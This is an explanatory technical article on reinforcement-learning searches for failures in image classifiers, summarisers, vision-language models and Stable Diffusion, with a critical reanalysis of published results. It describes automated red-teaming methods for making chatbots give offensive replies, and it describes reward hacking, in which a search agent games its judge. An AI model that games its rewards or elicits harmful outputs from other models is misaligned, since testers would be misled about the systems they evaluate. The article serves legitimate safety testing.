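# Using reinforcement learning to find where vision-language and image-generating models fail

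## How an agent can be trained to look for a model's failures

In reinforcement-learning failure search, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which inputs an AI model, called the target model, handles badly. The agent changes a prompt, a question or an image, observes the result, and earns a higher score when the result is wrong, biased or harmful. The target model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed throughout the search.

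Researchers have applied the method to vision-language models and diffusion models. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can give it a photograph and ask how many people are in it. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it in each of many steps. In a text-to-image system such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides those steps.

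*Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) scores both the model's output and the output a person would expect, and counts the model's output as a failure if the gap between the two scores exceeds a fixed threshold, ε. A smaller ε makes more outputs count as failures, so a failure count means little without knowing ε and how the outputs were scored.

The simplest failures are wrong answers. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (*CounterCount*, 2026) showed VLMs realistic pictures of familiar things with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked them to count those parts. When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the usual number.

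A socially biased output, such as a picture of a male scientist, may contain no error when viewed on its own. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion. An automatic face classifier labelled 82–99% of the scientists male, although women make up 48% of scientists in US workforce figures. Because the failure is in the proportion, finding it requires generating many pictures from the same prompt.

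A harmful output can hurt someone whether or not it is accurate. For example, a diffusion model might return a sexual picture for an innocent prompt, or a VLM might explain how to steal a parked car shown in a photograph. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) documents a text-only case in which the chatbot being tested gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own contact details.

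### Why a fixed set of tests misses failures

Models are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with known right answers. The counting experiment shows how a benchmark can hide a weakness. In an ordinary picture, the usual number of ears is also the correct number, so a model can answer correctly from memory without counting. The 16 VLMs that Alzahrani and colleagues tested were right 91.6% of the time on ordinary pictures but only 49.5% of the time on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the best result of any model on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

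*CounterCount* is a fixed set of 554 picture pairs. It exposes this weakness because its makers already suspected it and checked every pair by hand. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that hand-made tests take a lot of labour, reach only the weaknesses that people think of, and are the same for every model, even though models fail in different places.

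Testing every input is impractical. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes an audit of 27 image generators that used a single sentence pattern and varied only the demographic group (14 terms), the sex (2) and the occupation (8), which gave 14 × 2 × 8 = 224 prompts. A diffusion model produces a different image from different starting noise, so the auditors requested five images per prompt, or 1,120 per generator and 30,240 in all. If they had also varied the age, the setting and the art style, with ten options each, there would have been 224,000 prompts, and each generator would have had to produce 1.12 million images.

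The number of possible test photographs for a VLM grows just as fast. Three changes with five settings each, such as rotation, darkness and colour saturation, give 125 versions of one photograph. Ten such changes give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million versions, not counting the different questions that could be asked about each. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of these and needs a way to choose which.

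### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions in an unfamiliar environment to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The program learns by acting and adjusting its behavior based on the rewards it receives, without being shown the right decisions.

Four terms describe the set-up. The state is what the agent sees before it acts, such as a photograph or an unfinished prompt. An action is something the agent may do, such as darkening the photograph or filling in a profession. The reward is the number the agent receives after acting, which here is higher when the target model fails. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given state, which training changes. In a simulated flight, the agent may act dozens of times before the outcome is clear, so it has to maximise the sum of the rewards along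 the way. A search on an image generator can be much shorter, with only one prompt and one score.

An agent that has found one successful action faces a choice. It can repeat that action, which is exploitation, or try something less familiar that might turn out better, which is exploration. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, settle the matter with a formula that is common in tree search. In state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

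Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's running estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, N(s) is the number of times it has been in state s, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried action a there, and c is a constant that sets how much it explores. The square-root term gives a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried in that state.

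In an invented example, an agent has written 90 prompts about nurses, with an average reward of 0.6, and 10 about pilots, with an average of 0.4. With c at 0.5, adding the bonus gives nurse prompts a score of 0.6 + 0.11 = 0.71 and pilot prompts 0.4 + 0.34 = 0.74, so the agent tries a pilot prompt next, even though those have earned less on average. If the pilot average stays at 0.4, two more attempts shrink the bonus enough that nurse prompts score higher again. Other algorithms get a similar result by sometimes acting at random.

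### One turn of the loop

For example, an agent might fill in the blanks in the prompt "a photo of a ⟨profession⟩ in a ⟨place⟩" from a list of words for each. These lists make up the concept space, the set of named changes the agent may make. The agent begins with no preferences and happens to pick "scientist" and "laboratory". The target model draws ten pictures. A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, then scores them, counting nine men and one woman. If the tester expects 52% men, in line with the workforce, the gap is 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38. With a threshold of 0.2, this counts as a failure, and the agent receives a reward of 0.38.

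The learning algorithm then updates the policy, making "scientist" and "laboratory" somewhat more likely choices. The agent proposes another prompt and the loop repeats, often thousands of times. At the end, the tester has a list of inputs that made the target model fail, and may also have a failure landscape, a map of how often or how badly the model fails across the concept space. A failure mode is a region of the map where failures cluster and that a person can describe, such as "scientists in laboratories are shown as male".

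Training the agent requires only the target model's outputs, not access to its internals. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), a paper on testing language models, gives this as one reason for choosing reinforcement learning. Another reason is that a trained agent can produce more failing prompts with little computation.

The judge is the weak point because the agent sees only the judge's score, not what the tester intended. If the judge mistakes a blurred picture for a biased one, the agent will learn to produce blurred pictures. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that misses the reward's purpose.

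### Origins in aircraft and driving tests

The approach comes from aviation. Airliners carry collision avoidance systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and in the mid-2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing a new one, ACAS X. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues looked for rare near mid-air collisions, in which a prototype let two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Finding these by simulating flights at random would have taken an extremely large number of runs, so the researchers let an agent control the chance events in the simulator.

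The agent received a reward of zero for a near collision, minus infinity if the encounter ended without one, and, at every step before the end, the logarithm of the probability of what had just happened. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the highest total reward is the most likely path to a near collision. Without the probability term, the agent could have reached a near collision through a manoeuvre that no pilot would fly.

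If the reward is minus infinity whenever a search finds no failure, the agent has nothing to learn from until its first success. Lee and colleagues (2018) instead used a penalty equal to the distance of closest approach, so that a narrow miss scores better than a wide one. Their search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In several of the three-aircraft cases, every aircraft received the same instruction to climb, a flaw that the ACAS X developers already knew about. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Likewise, when a search on a VLM or image generator finds no failures, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

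Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The agent set the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors until the car hit someone. In one scenario, a neural-network policy needed about 800,000 simulator steps, while tree search needed 491 million. The difference was much smaller in another scenario, where the policy needed 800,000 steps and tree search needed 1.85 million. The researchers rewarded the agent for any collision, and in two of the three scenarios it found collisions that were the pedestrian's fault and so gave the car's designers nothing to fix.

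*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists reinforcement learning as one family of methods for finding failures, alongside optimisation and path planning, and identifies scale as a major challenge for all of them.

Sagar and colleagues searched for failures in image classifiers and Stable Diffusion, and Jain and colleagues trained a question writer against VLMs. Unlike the aviation design, neither group's reward formula includes a term for how probable an input is in real use, so a high score does not indicate how often users would run into the failure.

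### Frequency against coverage

A search can find many failures without finding many kinds of failure, as an experiment on simulated driving shows. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, put two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and asked the agent for up to 25 failures. It returned 25, all of one type, in which a pedestrian walked up to the leading car after it had stopped. The researchers then added a bonus that grew with the distance between a new failure's path and the paths of earlier ones. After the same number of search iterations, the agent again returned 25 failures. Of these, 15 were of the old type, 4 involved a car that braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 involved the second car running up too close behind the first.

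The two searches found the same number of failures, but one found three kinds and the other found only one. Failure rate, the usual measure of frequency, is the share of valid test inputs on which the target model fails. Coverage is the number of different kinds of failure a search finds. A developer who sees only the failure rate cannot tell whether 25 failures come from 25 different problems or from the same one.

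The same split appeared when the method was applied to language models. Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Human testers had mostly done this work, but Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model instead. One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. Without any training for this task, the question writer produced 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

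The researchers then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the classifier's estimate. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The agent had found one approach that worked and kept repeating it. A penalty for drifting away from the question writer's original wording reduced this repetition. Heavier penalties made the questions more varied but led to fewer offensive replies.

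A reward that is as large for the hundredth copy of a successful question as for the first does not encourage variety. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to repeat nearly identical attacks, while a language model that is only prompted writes varied attacks that seldom succeed. Jain and colleagues found a similar trade-off with VLMs. When they rewarded their question writer only for valid questions that the target model got wrong, the failure rate reached 66.7%, but the questions took a narrow set of forms. Adding rewards for variety lowered the failure rate to 47.6% and raised the number of distinct skills tested from 108 to 126.

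## Searching a grid of named changes with Q-learning

Sagar and colleagues presented their method at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning as a tool for engineers debugging models and public bodies auditing them. They tested it on programs that summarise text, on Stable Diffusion, and on image classifiers, which give each photograph one label from a fixed list. The method is easiest to understand on the classifiers, because every photograph comes with a correct label and a change such as "10 degrees of rotation" means the same thing each time.

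In symbols, their definition of failure as a gap between scores that exceeds a threshold is

Δ( m(y_human), m(y) | C ) > ε

Here C is the set of named changes, y is the model's output, y_human is the output a person would want, m is the scoring function and Δ is the gap. The tester chooses m, Δ and a non-negative ε. For classifiers, Sagar and colleagues suggest cross-entropy, which for a single photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.8 produces a gap of 0.22, and a probability of 0.3 produces a gap of 1.20. If ε is 1, the photograph with 0.3 counts as a failure, even if the model answered correctly because every other label scored lower. In their searches, the researchers used a simpler test and counted a failure whenever the model's top label was wrong.

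### The grid and the agent

The agent could rotate a photograph in steps of 5 degrees, darken it in steps of 0.1 and change its colour saturation in steps of 0.05. Each change has five settings, so the grid has 125 combinations, each identified by three numbers from 0 to 4. If the scales start at zero, (0, 0, 0) is the unmodified photograph and (2, 3, 1) is the same photograph rotated by 10 degrees and darkened by 0.3, with its saturation changed by 0.05.

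Sagar and colleagues set up the search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. It includes the states, the actions and the reward R, along with the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Here the agent draws a photograph s from the data and applies a change a, and the classifier labels the altered photograph s′.

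The agent tries to learn the value of each action in each state:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

The value of a change is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best change the agent could make next. E is the average over possible outcomes.

A table of these values would be far too large. The photographs came from ImageNet, which holds about a million, so with 125 actions the table would need about 125 million entries, most of which the agent would never fill. Sagar and colleagues therefore used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in a state and estimates the value of every action. It applies what it learns from one dark photograph of a penguin to similar photographs. It trains on random samples from a memory of past steps, called a replay buffer, so that a run of similar steps does not dominate its learning. An ordinary DQN picks an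 action by comparing a finite list of values, so it cannot directly handle continuous actions, such as rotation by any angle, although the researchers credit DQNs with this ability. Their experiments used finite lists of actions.

At the start of training, the agent chose every action at random. The share of random actions then fell gradually to 60%, and the agent chose the rest using its own estimates. DQN training usually ends with a much smaller random share because the aim is normally to act well, but Sagar and colleagues wanted to map the whole grid, so they kept the agent exploring.

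### Jumping across the grid and walking over it

In what the researchers call macroscopic exploration, a single action sets all three changes at once. The agent can jump from one corner of the grid to another, which suits a first look at where failures lie. The paper gives this rule for updating the estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r − Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received and α is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far one result moves an estimate. The published formula appears to be mistaken in subtracting the value of the next state and action. The usual rule for a one-step choice subtracts Q(s, a), the estimate being updated. Under the usual rule, if that estimate is 10, the reward is 20 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 11, and more rewards of 20 bring it towards 20. Under the published formula, if the value of the next state and action stayed at 5, the estimate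 would rise by 1.5 at every visit, even after passing 20.

Microscopic exploration starts from one point on the grid and moves in small, fixed steps, such as one notch darker. An engineer would use it to examine an area that the broad search had picked out. Its update is the standard Q-learning rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The middle term lets a step gain value by bringing the agent closer to a failure, even if the step doesn't cause one itself. Suppose that darkening a photograph by one notch has an estimated value of 4, and that the classifier still gets the darker photograph right, so the agent receives a reward of −1. Suppose also that the best action from the darker photograph has a value of 12. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the estimate for darkening rises from 4 to 4 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 12 − 4) = 4.58.

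When the walk starts from the unmodified photograph, it measures how much change is needed to alter the classifier's answer. An adversarial attack has a similar aim, since it looks for the smallest alteration that makes a model fail. Sagar and colleagues argue that testing only small alterations leaves most of the grid unexamined. They took a classifier trained to resist the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel slightly in the most damaging direction. The training had made the classifier more robust near (0, 0, 0), but it still failed at distant points such as (3, 4, 4).

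### The reward for one photograph

In the broad search on classifiers, the agent received

R = K · ln( score / (1 − score + const) ) if the label was wrong, and −1 if it was right.

The score is the highest probability the classifier gave to any label, so it measures the classifier's confidence in its answer. K is a scaling factor, and const is a small number that prevents division by zero. Sagar and colleagues do not give the value of either, so the example below assumes K = 10 and const = 0.001.

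The agent gets a photograph of an emperor penguin and chooses (2, 3, 1). The classifier labels the tilted, darkened picture "vulture" with a probability of 0.8, so the reward is 10 × ln(0.8 / 0.201) = 13.8. If the probability had been 0.95, the reward would have been 29.2. The formula therefore steers the agent towards confident mistakes, which is sensible because a user or a safety system can catch a low-confidence mistake more easily.

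The formula can also penalize the agent for finding mistakes that the classifier makes with low confidence. If "vulture" had been the top label with a probability of only 0.4, the logarithm would have been negative and the reward −4.1, which is worse than the −1 for a correct answer. With 1,000 possible labels, a top probability below one half is not unusual. If K is 1, a wrong answer earns less than a right one only when its probability is below about 0.27, but if K is 10 the cut-off is about 0.47. The true K was probably well above 1, because the paper plots single rewards for AlexNet, one of the classifiers, on a scale that runs to 160, and the logarithm alone could hardly get near that. An agent trained on this reward would learn to avoid changes that leave the classifier wrong but unsure, even though these are failures too.

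In the step-by-step search, the researchers subtracted 5 from the reward for every step the agent needed to reach a failure. In the penguin example, a failure after two steps would earn 13.8 − 10 = 3.8, and the same failure after four steps would earn −6.2. They chose 5 by training agents against ResNet50, another classifier, with penalties from 1 to 7 and counting the steps each trained agent took. Once the total penalty exceeded the reward for failure, the agents did worse and needed more steps. After training, the agent mostly chose strong darkening with little rotation or change of saturation, so darkening contributed most to the failures among these three changes.

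### Turning Q-values into a map

A trained network holds an estimate for every combination on every photograph. To make a failure landscape from these, Sagar and colleagues first convert the values for one photograph into shares that add up to 1:

P(aᵢ | s) = exp(Q(s, aᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(Q(s, aⱼ))

If there were only three combinations, with values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The researchers average each combination's share over many states and plot the 125 combinations as points in a cube, with axes for rotation, darkness and saturation. A point's colour shows the mean share, and its size shows what they call confidence, which is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the shares. A combination with a share of about 10% on every photograph has roughly the same mean as one with 30% on a third of the photographs and nothing on the rest, but its point is larger because its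 share varies less. Clicking on a point shows examples of the failures there.

A share shows how a change's Q-value compares with those of the other 124. It is not a probability of failure, although Sagar and colleagues refer at one point to the action with the "highest failure probability". Adding 10 to every Q-value would leave the shares unchanged, so a classifier that fails everywhere and one that fails almost nowhere could produce identical maps. The shares also depend on the scale of the rewards. If the three values above were 20, 10 and 0, the first change would take more than 99.9% of the total. A larger K can therefore make one change dominate a map that previously showed gradual differences, even if the classifier stays the same.

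The confidence measure can also make rarely visited points look certain. The researchers separate regions where the model fails, regions where it works, and regions the agent has hardly visited. But a neural network returns a value for every action, including those the agent has never tried. If the values for a point are similar across photographs, their standard deviation is small, however few times the agent has visited it. A tester also needs the number of visits to judge how much evidence supports a point.

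*LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024), a follow-up on image generation, drew the map from the average reward each action received. This map is easier to interpret because it shows observed rewards rather than the network's estimates, and its values don't have to add up to 1.

With more than three kinds of change, a cube is no longer enough, so Sagar and colleagues summarise a region by its Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the distributions in the region. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total effort needed to reshape one into the other, as if each were a heap of sand. The barycentre is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to all the distributions in the region.

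A person uses the map to decide which failures matter. Suppose a search finds that a car's object detector fails equally often in snow and in rain. If the car will drive only in a tropical city, the person can ignore the snow failures. Sagar and colleagues needed between one and four such decisions per model, far fewer than when people rate outputs throughout training. A person also has to choose the changes at the start, and the agent cannot find failures that depend on anything else. For spotting aircraft on the ground in overhead images, darkness and viewing angle are obvious choices. The researchers acknowledge that the choice is harder for social bias, because the auditor must already have some idea of what triggers it.

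### Results on classifiers and summarisers

The target classifiers were AlexNet, ResNet50 and EfficientNetV2 Large, which correctly label 56.5%, 80.9% and 85.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. All three were old by 2024, and AlexNet was mainly of historical interest.

Sagar and colleagues also tested two language models that summarise text, BART and T5. The agent received each text as a list of 1,024 numbers computed by BART and chose one of 16 edits, such as changing the tense of verbs or adding misspellings. The target model then summarised the edited text, and the researchers compared its summary with a human one using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share. The reward in the broad search was (1 − BLEU) × the length of the summary. The edit that stood out most was deleting a random word for BART and repeating a random word for T5.

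Multiplying by length invites reward hacking, because an agent can raise its reward by finding edits that make the model wordy. A summary of length 20 that shares nothing with the human version earns 20, while a summary of length 50 with a BLEU of 0.5 earns 25, even though it is much better. A good summary in different words also scores low on BLEU. In the step-by-step version, the reward was (1 − BLEU) minus the number of steps. Since the first term cannot exceed 1, saving one step always raised the reward at least as much as any loss of quality in the summary could.

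The researchers compared the agent with five simpler searches. One picked inputs at random. Three "greedy" searches began the same way, but after an input produced a failure, they raised the probability of picking it again by a weight of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. A "threshold" search kept trying one input until five tries in a row produced no failure, then moved to another. The table shows the agent's result beside the range for these five baselines, with times for 1,000 steps.

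| Target model | Count, baselines | Count, agent | Entropy, baselines | Entropy, agent | Seconds, baselines | Seconds, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 33–44 | 499 | 6.91–6.94 | 5.69 | 10.3–10.5 | 19.3 |
| ResNet50 | 18–22 | 153 | 6.79–6.86 | 5.88 | 25.3–26.4 | 40.2 |
| EfficientNetV2 Large | 11–22 | 109 | 6.79–6.89 | 5.99 | 286.4–290.5 | 399.8 |
| BART | 28–42 | 109 | 3.80–3.95 | 3.20 | 240.2–251.9 | 253.2 |
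| T5 | 27–35 | 83 | 3.70–3.84 | 3.10 | 108.3–113.6 | 120.5 |

Sagar and colleagues conclude that the agent discovers more failures than the other methods. It found 11 times as many as the best baseline on AlexNet, 7 times as many on ResNet50, 5 times as many on EfficientNet, and about 2.5 times as many on the two summarisers. They also consider the lower entropy an advantage because they take it as a sign that the agent is more certain of what it has found. The table gives one figure for each search and no spread over repeated runs, so it does not show how much the results would vary with a different random start.

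### What the counts measure

The paper does not define "count", but comparing the table with the rest of the paper suggests that it cannot be the total number of failures. The following analysis does not come from Sagar and colleagues.

AlexNet mislabels about 43% of unaltered photographs. It should therefore fail about 435 times in 1,000 random tries, the length of the timed runs, and about 2,170 times in 5,000 tries, the length of the classifier runs that the paper plots. The count for random search is 33, which would mean an error rate of about 3% over 1,000 tries or below 1% over 5,000. The searches may have used photographs that AlexNet handles better than average, but that could hardly lower its error rate so far.

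The entropy figures support the same conclusion. Entropy measures how evenly a search spreads over the available changes. If pᵢ is the share of change i, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is highest when all changes have equal shares, so the maximum for 125 changes is log₂ 125 = 6.97. The paper gives no unit, but with natural logarithms the maximum would be 4.83, so values near 6.9 must be in bits. Thirty-three failures can be spread over at most 33 different changes, which limits their entropy to log₂ 33 = 5.04. The table gives 6.92 for random search on AlexNet, so that figure must describe a larger set of events than 33 failures.

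In a follow-up, Sagar and colleagues report a similar figure called "Max Count", which suggests a likelier reading, that the figure is the number of failures at the single combination where the search found the most. A rough calculation is consistent with this. Over 5,000 random steps, each of the 125 combinations gets about 40 tries. If AlexNet fails on half of them, each combination collects about 20 failures, and by chance the highest of the 125 totals will be about 33. EfficientNet, with its error rate of 14%, would have about 6 failures per combination and a highest total of 12 or 13. The table's figures for random search are 33 for AlexNet and 13 for EfficientNet. ResNet50 fits less well. Its figure of 22 would require an error rate of about 30%, compared with 19% on unmodified photographs, though darkening could account for the difference. The calculation also assumes that the runs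 in the table lasted 5,000 steps, which the paper does not state.

If this reading is right, the comparison favors a search that repeats the same change. A search that applied one change 5,000 times and fooled the classifier 30% of the time would have a Max Count of 1,500, with every failure at one combination. Random search on a classifier that fails half the time would find 2,500 failures across the whole grid but have a Max Count of only about 33. In the follow-up, the DQN had the highest Max Count of three learning algorithms, 812 against 26 and 47, but the lowest total reward.

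Low entropy is then another measure of the same concentration. An entropy of 5.69 bits is equivalent to using 2^5.69, or about 52, of the 125 combinations equally and ignoring the others. The baselines' entropy of about 6.9 bits is equivalent to using about 120. Concentration is useful to a tester who wants the worst spot on the grid, but a tester who cares about coverage would prefer higher entropy. The figure of 52 also doesn't mean that the search found 52 combinations on which AlexNet does badly. A search that chose at random on 60% of its steps and repeated one combination on the rest would have an entropy of 5.1 bits, equivalent to about 35 combinations, even though it had learned only one failure.

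The baselines, unlike the agent, also could not learn which changes to make. According to the appendix of Sagar and colleagues, the greedy and threshold searches learn which inputs to favour, and these are ImageNet classes for the classifiers and article texts for the summarisers. A greedy search could learn that AlexNet has trouble with vultures, but not that it has trouble with dark photographs. Its entropy, close to the maximum, confirms that it chose the changes almost at random. The table therefore shows that a search that learns which changes to make will concentrate on some of them more than searches that do not. To find out whether a neural network and Q-learning add anything, one would have to compare the agent with a simple program that also learns which changes to make, for instance by keeping a running average of the reward for each combination.

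The agent's lead over random search on the classifiers is smaller once running time is counted. The appendix describes the agent's execution time as lower, but its table shows a higher time for every model. On AlexNet, the agent took 19.3 seconds for 1,000 steps, enough time for almost 1,900 steps of random search. The difference is smaller when the target model is slow, and on BART it was about one second out of 250.

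For a grid of 125 points, a tester may not need a search. Trying every combination on 40 photographs takes 5,000 classifications, as many as the plotted runs, and gives a direct estimate of the failure rate at each point, with a standard error of at most 8 percentage points. Unlike with the map of Q-values, the tester could see from these estimates whether the classifier fails often or seldom, and they would include low-confidence mistakes as well as confident ones. Learning can help more on larger grids, where a full test takes many more classifications. Sagar and colleagues ran their agent on up to 15,625 combinations, for which the same test would take 625,000 classifications. They report that computing time grew more slowly than exponentially with the size of the grid, but computing time does not measure how many of the failures on a grid that size the search would find.

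## Searching for social bias in image generators

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) defines representation bias as output distributions that favour some demographic groups over others. A single picture of a male scientist therefore cannot show that an image generator has this bias. A search for it has to generate many pictures from a prompt and estimate each group's share of them before classifying the prompt as a failure.

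### How many pictures a measurement needs

Ten pictures are too few to tell whether a prompt produces 50% men or 65%. A generator that draws men half the time will draw seven or more men in 17% of ten-picture batches, and one that draws men 65% of the time will draw five or fewer in 25% of them. The standard error of a measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of pictures. For p = 0.5, it is 16 percentage points with 10 pictures and 5 with 100.

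For a test that wrongly flags the balanced generator 5% of the time and catches the 65% generator 80% of the time, the number of pictures is approximately

n = [ (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.65 · 0.35)) / 0.15 ]² ≈ 85

If the tester is comparing two prompts and knows neither share in advance, the same reliability takes about 170 pictures per prompt. Recent audits work on this scale. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used 100 pictures per prompt, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) compared two commercial generators using 3,200 pictures for four prompts.

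An auditor can generate fewer pictures by averaging over many prompts, but opposite biases then cancel out. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) compares two measures of bias. With two genders, Bias-P is the average distance of each prompt's male share from one half, and Bias-W is the distance of the male share across all prompts from one half. If one prompt gives only men and another only women, Bias-P is 0.5 and Bias-W is 0. The paper proves that Bias-W never exceeds Bias-P, so a balanced average does not rule out heavily skewed prompts.

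Measuring each prompt separately overstates bias when the batches are small. With ten pictures per prompt, a perfectly fair generator would have an expected Bias-P of 0.12, because chance moves most batches away from an even split and the measure ignores the direction. A search makes this worse because it selects the extremes. Among 100 fair prompts with ten pictures each, about five will show eight or more men, and the search would report those five. The tester has to generate new pictures for the reported prompts to find out which are really biased.

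The result also depends on the generator's settings, such as the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that a bias correction that works at one scale may fail at another.

### The Stable Diffusion search

Sagar and colleagues used their deep Q-network to look for biased and badly drawn pictures from Stable Diffusion v1-4. They wrote 21 sentence templates, such as "Create an image of a ⟨attribute⟩ ⟨profession⟩ brainstorming new ideas in a ⟨place⟩". Other templates described the person gardening, practising yoga or building a robot. The agent received a random template and filled the blanks with one of three attributes (unique, distinctive, cool), three professions (scientist, artist, professor) and three places (corporate office, research center,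 classroom). That makes 27 combinations and 567 prompts. At the reported speed of 1.5 seconds per picture, drawing 85 pictures for every prompt would take about 20 hours.

All the templates ask for "an image", so the agent could not discover whether the format affects bias. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, found that it does. On average, the proprietary generators they tested gave biased outputs 25.9% of the time when asked for photos. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics.

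#### The reward from human ratings

In one version of the search, people scored each picture for bias and for quality, and the agent received the average of

bias × quality

over the ratings in an episode. Sagar and colleagues collected 1,000 ratings over 100 episodes, and their appendix describes a survey of 50 participants. Both scores normally ran up to 10. A score of −1 marked an invalid picture, such as a completely black one.

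The researchers wanted the agent to find the words that gave the most bias and the worst quality, but multiplying the two scores cannot reward both. If a high quality score means a good picture, a picture with a bias of 8 earns 72 when its quality is 9 and only 16 when its quality is 2, so the agent learns to avoid bad pictures. If a high score means a bad picture, an ugly picture without any bias still earns 0. The penalty for invalid pictures can also turn into a reward. If a rater gives a black picture −1 on both scales, it earns (−1) × (−1) = 1, while a good picture with a bias of 0 earns 0.

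The ratings probably measure how stereotyped individual pictures looked. The paper does not mention showing raters several pictures from the same prompt, and 1,000 ratings come to fewer than two per prompt, or about 37 per combination. A rater who sees one picture of a male professor has to guess whether the next nine would also show men.

#### The reward from CLIP

Human ratings are expensive, so Sagar and colleagues also tried a substitute based on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The embeddings of a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions, which gives them a higher cosine similarity. The reward was

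R = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity of prompt and picture)

A picture with a similarity of 0.30 to its prompt gets a reward of 70, and one with a similarity of 0.20 gets 80. The agent therefore looks for pictures that do not match their prompts. This reward is a reasonable measure of one kind of failure, but it does not measure gender bias. For the prompt "a scientist in a corporate office", ten clear pictures of male scientists in an office get a low reward because they match the prompt well, while pictures of five men and five women in a room that looks nothing like an office get a higher one.

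CLIP's own biases may even push the reward in the wrong direction. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested CLIP and other scoring models on matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race and gender. The models tended to score male faces higher for occupations that employ mostly men and female faces higher for those that employ mostly women. The effect was weaker when a uniform or background also indicated the job. A stereotypical picture's higher match score lowers its reward under the formula above, so an agent trained on this reward would, if anything, learn to avoid the prompts that produce the most stereotypical pictures.

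Sagar and colleagues nevertheless report that the agent learned similar policies from the two rewards, and they conclude that CLIP is an effective stand-in for human feedback. Their evidence is a Wasserstein distance of 0.0011 between the distributions produced by the two rewards. However, they also use a distance of 0.00134 to show how far fine-tuning shifted the same generator's failures. If the two figures are on the same scale, the difference between human and CLIP rewards is about four-fifths as large as a change they treat as meaningful. A more convincing test would check whether the same combinations ranked highest under both rewards, and whether those combinations produced the most uneven shares of men and women.

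Even a close match would not show that CLIP detects bias. Both rewards could depend on something else, such as how well the generator drew the scene. The search singled out a distinctive artist in a research center, an odd pairing that might be hard for the generator to draw.

#### What the search found

Stable Diffusion drew 1.65 men for every woman over the prompts of interest, or about 62% men. This figure comes from counting the people in the pictures, so it is more reliable evidence of bias than either reward.

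The agent also had a higher failure "count" than the simpler searches, 85 against 18–31, and a lower entropy, 3.65 against 4.25–4.32. As with the classifiers, these figures show that the agent concentrated on fewer combinations, not that it found more kinds of bias. The paper does not give the threshold at which a picture counted as a failure. The agent's extra computation added little time, because generating the pictures took nearly all of it. The agent took 1,495 seconds for 1,000 steps, compared with 1,463–1,491 for the other searches.

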